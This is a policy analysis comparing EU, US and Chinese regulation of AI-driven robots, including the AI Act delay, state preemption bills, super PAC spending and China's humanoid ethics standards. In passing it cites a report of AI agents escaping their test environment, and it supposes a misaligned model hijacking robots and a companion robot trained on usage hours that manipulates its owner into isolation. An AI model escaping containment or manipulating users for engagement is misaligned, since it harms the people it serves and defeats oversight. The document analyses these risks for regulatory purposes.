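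After the deal, DIGITALEUROPE announced that a typical smaller manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. That seems too high, because the figure covers the whole cost of complying. It comes from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and includes over €200,000 for outside certification and about €100,000 a year for staff. The delegated act is supposed to bring the requirements back, so manufacturers will still have to pay to meet them and will save only the cost of duplicated work.

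ZVEI also says the level of protection stays the same, yet it lists companies being able to assess themselves again as one of the benefits. Replacing an outside assessor with the manufacturer reduces scrutiny, even if the written requirements are identical. The Machinery Regulation limits this reduction because it requires an outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions.

### The trade unions' objection

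In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's case. They imagine a forklift whose AI system should brake if a collision is imminent. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise them as a person, and the driver has to slam on the brakes. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault, because there is no record.

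This is a malfunction in the terms used for rogue robots, and the AI Act's requirements on testing, training data and logs would be directly relevant to it. Ståhl and Romani say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They are right about training data, but the regulation does have rules on record-keeping and self-evolving behaviour, which should help to explain a failure like this one.

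Their argument about standards is stronger. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may follow the ones written for the AI Act, and the law will then presume that their machines meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. The Commission has yet to write most of the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, so for now a manufacturer that ignores the AI Act's standards on training data breaks no specific rule. Many of the standards aren't ready either.

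Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, similarly feared the deal would weaken consumer protection. BEUC also objected to a clause that lets the Commission limit the AI Act's duties for other products without a new law. The final version allows this only where the law covering a product protects people at least as well, so the clause is narrower than BEUC feared.

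### The opposite complaint

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies Politico interviewed found the EU's wider campaign against red tape too slow and complicated.

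Raposo's description fits lifts and toys well, because their makers face much the same duties a year later. It fits machinery less well, because the Commission has to rewrite those duties and could make them lighter or heavier. It is harder to judge whether the Act overregulates. The Commission and the industry have estimated what the high-risk rules cost, but the rules have never applied, so nobody can yet measure the injuries they would prevent.

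The burdens that Raposo expects to survive are largely the same rules as the protections that the unions fear losing, so the text of the delegated act should disappoint Raposo, the unions or both.

### How long is the gap?

Ståhl and Romani call the wait until August 2028 a two-year limbo. Measured against the original law, it is shorter. The AI Act's duties for machinery were not due until August 2027, so workers had no right to them during the first of those two years anyway:

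August 2028 − August 2027 = 1 year.

The high-risk rules for lifts and toys are delayed by the same extra year. If the Commission finishes on time, moving machinery to another law will not have delayed its rules any further.

The high-risk duties for lifts start on 2 August 2028 unless lawmakers postpone them again, but those for robots start only once a delegated act includes them, so a late act would delay them. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that to four. To meet the August date safely, the Commission would therefore need to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028. If manufacturers needed a year to redesign and retest a robot, they would have to see the final text by August 2027. The omnibus exists partly because the EU missed earlier deadlines for standards and authorities, which is a reason to doubt that it will meet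 this one comfortably.

The change simplifies the rules but also creates a period of weak regulation. A single set of rules for each machine is a sensible aim, basic machine safety rules will get stricter in January 2027, and EU liability law will still let injured people claim compensation. But the duties that deal with AI itself will be missing or incomplete for at least a year longer than the EU planned, while humanoid shipments are growing quickly. The omnibus lists the risks these duties address, including "unpredictable model behaviour" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties", which are close to misalignment and hijacking.

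The EU wrote detailed duties in 2024 without the standards or assessors needed to make them work, and then had to scale them back. This gives some support to people who think robot rules are premature. But the gaps were administrative, and delaying the law would not have filled them, because committees had little reason to write standards for a law that did not exist. The episode is better evidence for starting the technical work early than for leaving robots unregulated.

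## The US fight over AI rules and the 2026 elections

Unlike the EU, which delayed duties already written into law, the US has no general AI law. Its AI rules come mostly from presidential orders, federal agencies and individual states. A period of weak regulation, meaning years in which AI rules are absent, delayed, suspended or unenforced, could therefore begin there without a vote in Congress.

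### A revoked order and a vetoed bill

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It needs no vote in Congress, so the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

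Trump has since taken some safety measures of his own. In June 2026 he ordered voluntary government reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His successor could cancel those too. A company designing a robot that will be on sale for a decade can't count on such rules lasting.

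In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down completely. Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them. That is a fair point about robots, because a small model running inside a kitchen robot can hurt somebody, and SB 1047 would not have covered it.

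In September 2025, about a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. This law also doesn't cover a robot that scalds one person at a time.

### Preemption with nothing to replace it

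Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It doesn't necessarily weaken regulation. For example, a federal safety standard for car brakes overrides a state's different standard, but only once the federal standard is in force. Preemption is dangerous when it removes state rules before a federal standard replaces them.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

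Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would leave in place state rules on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. The effort against state laws therefore began before Congress had passed a national law to replace them.

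A president can't abolish a state law by order. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted, and EPIC replied that the agency had no such power. By late November none of these efforts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

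Pressure can lead a state to change its law even when the legal argument is weak. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Trump's order singled it out for criticism, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the change.

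### The three-year override

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would trade state AI rules for federal ones. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed private auditors. Roll Call reported fines of up to $1 million a day.

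The draft's effect on robots depends on its definition of "development," which covers everything a developer does before releasing a model, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate products that contain the model, for example by requiring an emergency stop on every home robot. The woman with the scalded hand could still sue, because *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists product liability among the claims that would survive.

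But a state could not make a model developer test for dangerous plans before releasing the model to robot makers. A robot maker that fine-tuned someone else's model for its own machine would count as a developer too. The override would allow most state rules on malfunction and hijacking but block the early model checks needed to address misalignment. A state might try to get round this by requiring the test after the model's release but before anyone sells the robot. Courts would have to decide whether that was allowed.

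The federal audits would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. A start-up building a specialised robot model would probably fall below both thresholds, so it would face no federal audit, and no state could regulate the model's development either.

The override could start immediately, but the auditors would need test methods and trained staff that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that this order of events "risks a gap in which operative state law is gone". The override and the audits would both expire three years after the act became law, unless Congress renewed them. If licensing the first auditors took 18 months, they would have only 18 months left to work.

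Trahan's office argued that the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged, but opponents were not persuaded. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". On 17 June a coalition of Massachusetts groups wrote to Trahan asking her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

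The criticism had some effect. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases, and in July they introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act.

### Money aimed at legislators

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one for AI, started in August 2025. Its biggest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single national standard. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) wrote that the industry's super PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

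AI money also went to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidates. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, on Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who lost. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law.

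Other legislators could easily conclude that writing an AI safety law will bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them. If that deters them from writing bills, campaign money can weaken regulation without changing any votes in Congress. The effect is nearly impossible to measure because nobody can count the bills that were never written.

However, the Bores race is poor evidence that voters punish candidates for regulating AI. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

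### The November results

The AI super PAC networks turned cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Over the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in competitive races. In the twelve with a result by the morning of 4 November, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

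Those totals reflect cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending, because over $64 million of the losing money was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio. The AI money in White's list comes to roughly $7.6 million behind losers and $2.5 million behind winners, including money from groups that want stricter rules.

Some of the races show how poorly the results fit a simple story of industry against regulation:

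| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from two industry super PACs | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from a group that wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
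| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans from Public First | Evans lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques from Public First | Marques lost |

In Florida, the camp that wants light regulation backed the winner. Party probably mattered more than AI policy in most of these contests, since Democrats did well that night and many of the losers were Republicans.

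Where AI did matter, the issue was often the data centres that run it. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that opposition to data centres shaped key races. But people can oppose a data centre next to their town without wanting limits on household robots.

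The defeats may still reduce the deterrent. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and both networks can raise more before 2028. The crypto industry's main super PAC, the model for the AI ones, also did badly in competitive races but still reported a 92% win rate. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had backed 74 strong favourites, all of whom won. Spending a little on candidates who would win anyway can still buy goodwill in Congress.

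### Fear of losing to China

Trump also defended light rules in his December 2025 order, writing that the US is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He chiefly meant China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025).

The worry about losing to China has a factual basis in robotics, because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. But it could be used to postpone safety rules indefinitely, since people can argue that rules would stop America from catching up if it is behind or make it lose its lead if it is ahead.

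The argument that regulation would help Chinese competitors is also weaker for robots than for AI models. A rule that every robot sold in the US must have an emergency stop would bind Chinese and American manufacturers alike, so neither would gain an advantage in the US market. American companies would be at a disadvantage only in countries with looser rules. Fear of China has already produced one strict robot rule, the FCC's refusal to approve new foreign models. That rule puts the burden on foreign manufacturers, which helps to explain why it was politically easier than a safety requirement for all robots.

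### The case for one national standard

People who want a single, light-touch standard have better arguments than the race with China. Trump complained in the order that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Obernolte and Trahan made a bipartisan case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI risks do not stop at state lines and that a framework written by both parties could survive changes of Congress and president. Such a law would at least be harder to cancel than Biden's order was.

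The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for robots than for chatbots. A software company can write a different report for each state, though it will pay more in legal fees. If California required a stop button on a robot's chest and Texas required one on its back, the manufacturer would have to build two versions or fit both buttons.

This is a good argument for one standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should be light. A strict national standard would solve the patchwork problem equally well. States can also adopt similar rules without being overridden. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* praises California, New York and Illinois for moving towards a common baseline, which the company calls "reverse federalism". That position is odd given Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, which spent millions against a co-author of New York's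 law. But Brockman and his wife made those donations personally, and OpenAI can say that its own policy is different.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds some value in the variety of state AI laws, describing the states as laboratories for testing different approaches. Congress could then copy whatever worked. Such experiments would help lawmakers regulate robots, because no legislature yet knows which requirements would prevent the most injuries.

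### What the public thinks

In the US, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. These figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

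These polls make it riskier for politicians to be seen helping the industry and make preemption harder to sell. They are weaker evidence that voters support any particular law. Someone worried about job losses, data centres or fake videos may think AI is moving too fast and have no opinion about robots. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

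### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is the leading House bill. It would bar states from adding duties for AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Larger developers would have greater obligations. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers would have to report losing control of a model. In supporting the bill, Representative Erin Houchin cited the OpenAI agents that had just broken out of their test environment (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

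On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed changing the override to what she calls "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This would answer Carson's complaint about a ceiling. It would also bring back some of the patchwork, and somebody would have to decide whether a state law or the federal one protects people more.

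A plan from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would require AI developers to manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, but would override state laws on the same subject. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

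These proposals hardly mention robots. The June draft has no section on them, although its definition of AI is broad enough to include systems in "physical hardware" that carry out physical actions. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention them. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or do $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a misaligned frontier model took over a fleet of robots and attacked people, that could qualify. If robots in a thousand kitchens each scalded someone's hand, that would not, because each injury is a separate incident. The Sanders–Casar ban also targets AI systems by their capabilities, whether or not they have a body.

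The other AI bills before Congress deal with different problems. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes proposals on sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material and Medicare payments for services that use algorithms. The main robotics bill is still Obernolte's, which would create an advisory commission on competitiveness.

That suits the robotics companies that want voluntary standards, federal money and simpler regulation. In 2025 the Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's main American trade body, called for a national robotics strategy with a federal robotics office, tax incentives for buying robots and more training. Such an office would promote robots and might collect useful information about them, but it would not regulate their safety.

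None of these bills would clearly prevent a state from requiring an emergency stop on home robots. The FRONTIER Act preserves state rules on how people deploy and use AI. A state legislature could therefore pass such a requirement in 2027, though the administration's task force might sue the state and legislators might worry about the super PACs.

Congress has been slow to act on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The June draft met opposition from both left and right, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This deadlock has protected state laws better than any court ruling has, but it also prevents Congress from passing its own safety rules.

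The election does not end the deadlock. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A strict federal law on robots before then would need his signature or many Republican votes.

### How many robots four weak years would leave behind

Suppose that no new robot rules take effect for four years, the length of a presidential term. Suppose also that makers ship 82,000 humanoids in the first year and that sales double every year after that:

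82,000 + 164,000 + 328,000 + 656,000 = 1,230,000.

If no humanoid robots are scrapped, about 1.23 million would be in use when the rules took effect. Because sales would be doubling each year, more than half of those robots would have been sold in the fourth year. Rules that came one year sooner would leave 574,000 unregulated machines, while a fifth year of delay would raise the total to more than 2.5 million.

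The starting figure is probably too high. With 50,000 robots in the first year, the total would be 750,000. Both totals are worldwide, and the American share would be smaller, particularly while the FCC's ban lasts. Sales could also grow faster or slower than the assumed doubling. Shipments have lately grown much faster, but many of the orders came from laboratories and entertainment companies that may not need a second robot.

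### What a software update could mend

A late law would matter less if manufacturers could fix the robots already in people's homes over the internet. They could fix some of the faults:

| Fault | Could an update mend it? |
|---|---|
| The robot obeys strangers | Yes, by checking who is speaking and limiting what visitors can ask for |
| Hackers know of a hole in its software | Usually, while the manufacturer is still in business |
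| The model makes dangerous plans | Partly, with a better model or added checks, if the robot can run them |
| The robot keeps no record of accidents | Only if it has enough storage |
| It moves too fast | Yes in normal use, but a hijacker could remove the limit |
| It pushes too hard | Only partly, because new software can't lighten a heavy arm or add a missing force sensor |
| It has no emergency stop that works without the model | No |

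Updates work best against hijacking, because many of its causes are in software. They also help with bad judgement. If a model turned out to be misaligned, the manufacturer could replace it, provided the robot installs updates without the model's cooperation.

Excess force is harder to deal with, because a limit that exists only in software can fail along with the software. A robot without touch sensors also can't tell whether its arm has touched a cushion or a child. Robots without an emergency stop would need a switch and a circuit that cuts or safely limits the motors' power, and somebody would have to fit these to every robot by hand. If the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, there might be nobody responsible.

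This suggests that a divided legislature should first require a stop circuit, touch sensors and storage for accident records, because every robot sold without them will probably stay that way. These requirements also avoid most of the argument over preemption, since they don't regulate how a company trains its AI. Rules about who may give a robot orders can wait a little, because manufacturers could apply them to old machines later.

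On some robots, even faults that an update could fix may have to be fixed by January 2029, because the FCC has guaranteed updates for approved foreign models only until then. If the four years of weak regulation began in January 2027, the new rules would arrive in January 2031, two years after the guarantee ends.

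## China's draft ethics standard for humanoid robots

China has started writing rules for robots, while American politicians argue about the companies that develop AI. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. The market is young, but Chinese companies already make most of the world's humanoids.

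### What the ministry proposed

The ethics document is closer to an outline than a draft standard, though news reports call it a draft. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on the plan to write nine mandatory national standards. A longer consultation on the full text normally follows.

*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), published by the state news agency, summarizes the planned requirements. A humanoid would have to keep telling people it is a robot while it is on. It would need the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and a one-click control to turn off its emotional mode. Manufacturers would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship and could not design robots to lure people into emotional dependence. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

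Other clauses deal with data. The robot would need informed consent, protect privacy automatically in intimate settings, encrypt biometric data such as face scans, and delete stored data within set time limits. Whoever scrapped the robot would have to permanently erase all its data. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) adds, citing the German news site heise, that companies should not put basic safety and care functions behind a paywall.

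The other eight standards got much less attention. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects as electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines.

China's Standardisation Law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, so the final versions would have legal force, but none is binding yet. *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), published by the news aggregator AiSeek, gives each standard an 18-month drafting cycle. If that is right and work starts this month, the texts will be ready around June 2028, only two months before the EU's deadline for its own machinery rules.

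### The voluntary rules that came first

In July 2024 five organisations in Shanghai, including the city's law society and its AI industry association, published the *Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines*. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should protect human dignity and ensure that humanoids do not threaten human safety. They should also set up risk warnings and emergency response systems, and train users to operate the robots lawfully and ethically. The guidelines had no legal force, and their aims were so broad that an inspector would have struggled to measure compliance.

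National work began in earnest in December 2025, when MIIT set up a standards committee. Two months later, the committee published a plan that sorts future standards into six groups, one of which is safety and ethics (Huanqiu, *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布*, 2026). By August, MIIT was consulting on a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028 (周, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*, 2026).

The committee's life-cycle standard, published in June 2026, is more concrete. It gives every humanoid a 29-character identity code, and manufacturers must register each robot sold or used in China. Anyone who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must test the robot again. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026) reports that over 100 companies had assigned codes to about 28,000 robots by early June, and that Unitree had connected all of its machines. One reason for the standard, according to the committee's chairman,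 Xie Shaofeng, is that without a trustworthy record it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user or the product was at fault.

Registration could also shorten what Liu calls observational lag, though the register was still incomplete. The ministry says China built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

In October the market regulator approved the first six national standards for humanoids, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). They take effect on 1 April 2027, but RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended, so companies may ignore them. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers a simulated test course. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), robots should, among other requirements, grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85%, and move no faster than 0.5 metres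 per second when close to people.

The speed limit is a useful one, because the energy of a moving robot rises with the square of its speed. For a 40-kilogram robot,

½ × 40 × 1² = 20 joules at 1 metre per second

½ × 40 × 0.5² = 5 joules at 0.5 metres per second.

Halving a robot's speed removes three-quarters of its kinetic energy but does not protect anyone the robot falls on. The grasping requirements are modest, since a robot could pass while fumbling 15 of every 100 fragile objects.

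The newest document before the December proposal was a set of ethics guidelines for robot research, which the science ministry published on 30 November. Under the guidelines, developers should make sure that people can pause, adjust or stop a robot and keep final control over its decisions and actions. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026) describes extra requirements for robots that keep learning and adapt their own behaviour. Developers of these robots should specify which decisions the robot may take alone and where a person must confirm. They should also assess the risks again after a major update or a change of setting (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). But the ministry issued the guidelines for researchers' "reference" (谷, 2026, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*), so they are not binding either.

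### Which rogue robots would the ethics standard stop?

Few clauses in China's draft ethics standard for humanoid robots address robots going rogue. Most concern deception, privacy and loneliness, which are real problems, but a robot can cause them while doing exactly what its maker wants.

| Proposed clause | Help against a rogue robot |
|---|---|
| Constant notice that it is a robot | None |
| One-click switch for the emotional mode | Very little, because the rest of the robot keeps running |
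| Confirmation before intimate contact | Some, against a malfunction that leads to unwanted touching |
| Ban on encouraging dependence | Some, against one kind of misalignment |
| Encrypted biometric data | Some, against a hijacker who wants to pass as the owner |
| Unalterable identity code | None beforehand, but it helps investigators and recalls afterwards |
| No paywall for basic safety functions | Some, against malfunction |

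Headlines about an "off switch" are easy to misread because the switch turns off only the humanoid's emotional mode, and the robot could still pour boiling water on someone's hand. The summary by 周 and 张 mentions no emergency stop and no way for a person to override the robot. The research guidelines do include stopping the robot, but 温 describes no requirement that the stop work independently of the AI model.

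The clause on dependence is relevant to misalignment. Suppose a company wants a companion robot to make its owner happy, and trains it on a score that rises with hours of conversation. The robot may learn to talk the owner out of phoning a daughter, because the call would leave less time for talking to the robot. This would be the same type of misalignment as the tidying robot's. The research guidelines address the cause by telling developers not to make longer use or stronger attachment a training goal. An inspector could check that by reading the company's training records. The rule would not help with a robot that had learned some other unwanted goal.

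The identity code shows which robot was involved but not what it did. In the scalded woman's case, the code would help most if the register also listed the version of the AI model in each robot. Regulators could then find every make of robot that shared the fault.

Two of the aims also conflict. Deleting data quickly protects the owner's privacy, but it may destroy evidence the owner needs for a lawsuit three months later. If the robot stops recording in the bathroom, there may be no video of an accident there. The planned standard on data recording will have to specify what data a robot keeps after an injury, and for how long.

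The lesser-known standards could do more against rogue robots than the ethics standard. Mechanical safety rules could limit force and require a physical stop. Cryptography rules could make manufacturers sign their updates and encrypt the robot's connections, to protect against the mass hijacking that RAND fears. Data-recording rules could preserve the evidence investigators need. These are hopes based on the standards' subjects, since nobody has published the requirements.

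### The manufacturers' part in the drafting

The ministry said Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the ethics standard, according to a CNN report that Modern Robotics & A.I. relayed. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and AgiBot's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, are also vice-chairs of MIIT's standards committee.

Engineers know things that officials don't. *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* (陈, 2026) reports Peng's finding that touch matters in nearly 80% of the factory tasks that people do well and traditional automation does badly. Peng wants standards for touch sensors, which would also make robots safer around children. Without engineers like Peng, a committee could easily write a rule that doesn't fit the robots it covers, which is the usual risk with early rules.

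The companies also have a lot of money at stake, and UBTech has the clearest conflict of interest. In June it launched a line of lifelike companion robots with an AI model that recognises emotions. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports 13,361 advance orders, more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids that UBTech sold in 2025. The cheapest version costs about $17,600, so if every buyer goes through with the purchase, the orders are worth at least

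13,361 × $17,622 ≈ $235 million.

UBTech calls the robots "emotional companionship" devices and insists they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". The company is also helping to write the standard, which would limit "excessive" emotional companionship. The definition of "excessive" will determine how UBTech can sell the robots.

A manufacturer might use that position to weaken the rule. It might instead support demanding rules that it already meets and smaller rivals can't afford to meet, a tactic Ng accused large AI companies of using. UBTech had already begun applying the principles of a voluntary industry initiative on companion robots in July. Humanoid.guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System* reported that people in the market expected standards to favour companies able to meet consistent benchmarks.

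The voluntary standards suggest that requirements may be low when manufacturers help to set them. E Lei, who handles standards at the robot centre that led the drafting on movement, told Beijing Daily that the numbers came from repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and customers, and that they are minimums. One of them is a walking speed of at least 1 metre per second on flat ground. The centre's own robot has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, an average of more than 11 metres per second. A low minimum is reasonable if the purpose is to include start-ups. But this would be a poor way to set limits in a mandatory safety standard, because a limit on force should depend on what injures a person, not on what today's robots can do.

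Manufacturers should therefore supply test data and say what is technically possible, but people who don't sell robots should decide how much risk is acceptable. Jae-Seong Lee also complains that standards groups do not systematically include older adults. This matters because older adults may want more or less companionship from robots than officials think proper.

### Do early rules slow the industry or help it?

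China has shown that a government can start setting standards early. Its committee proposed nine mandatory standards about a year after it was set up. E Lei contrasted this with older industries, which usually added standards only after mass production had begun.

Some standards help to sell robots. Wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points in Chinese electrical substations, and humanoids might. 周 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*, says the lack of standards is holding back large-scale use of humanoids there because it makes operators afraid to use them. A buyer who can compare robots on the same test takes less risk. Wang similarly said that robots can't do real work without industry standards.

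That evidence is about technical specifications, which manufacturers tend to like. A ban on encouraging dependence, however, could make a popular product less popular. It might still build trust, especially among people buying a robot for an elderly parent, but nobody has tested this. Most of the reporting also comes from state media, which are unlikely to give much space to companies that disagree with the government's rules.

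Revenue at China's larger robotics companies rose 24.5% in the first half of 2026, to 165.5 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). This growth shows that talk of rules did not drive customers away, but it doesn't show what mandatory humanoid standards would cost, because none were in force.

Timing matters as well. The ministry expects China to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, a much higher figure than Counterpoint's forecast of worldwide shipments. Even if production then stopped growing, an 18-month drafting period would add

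100,000 × 1.5 = 150,000 robots

before the texts were finished. With 50,000 a year it would be 75,000. E Lei expects humanoids to take off in some uses between 2028 and 2030, so standards finished in mid-2028 would miss the first robots but could reach most of the later ones.

### What nobody knows about enforcement

The one-click switch and the constant notice would meet Brooks's demand for an explicit change of behaviour, because an inspector could check both in a few minutes. The limit on "excessive" companionship would meet it only if the final text defines "excessive".

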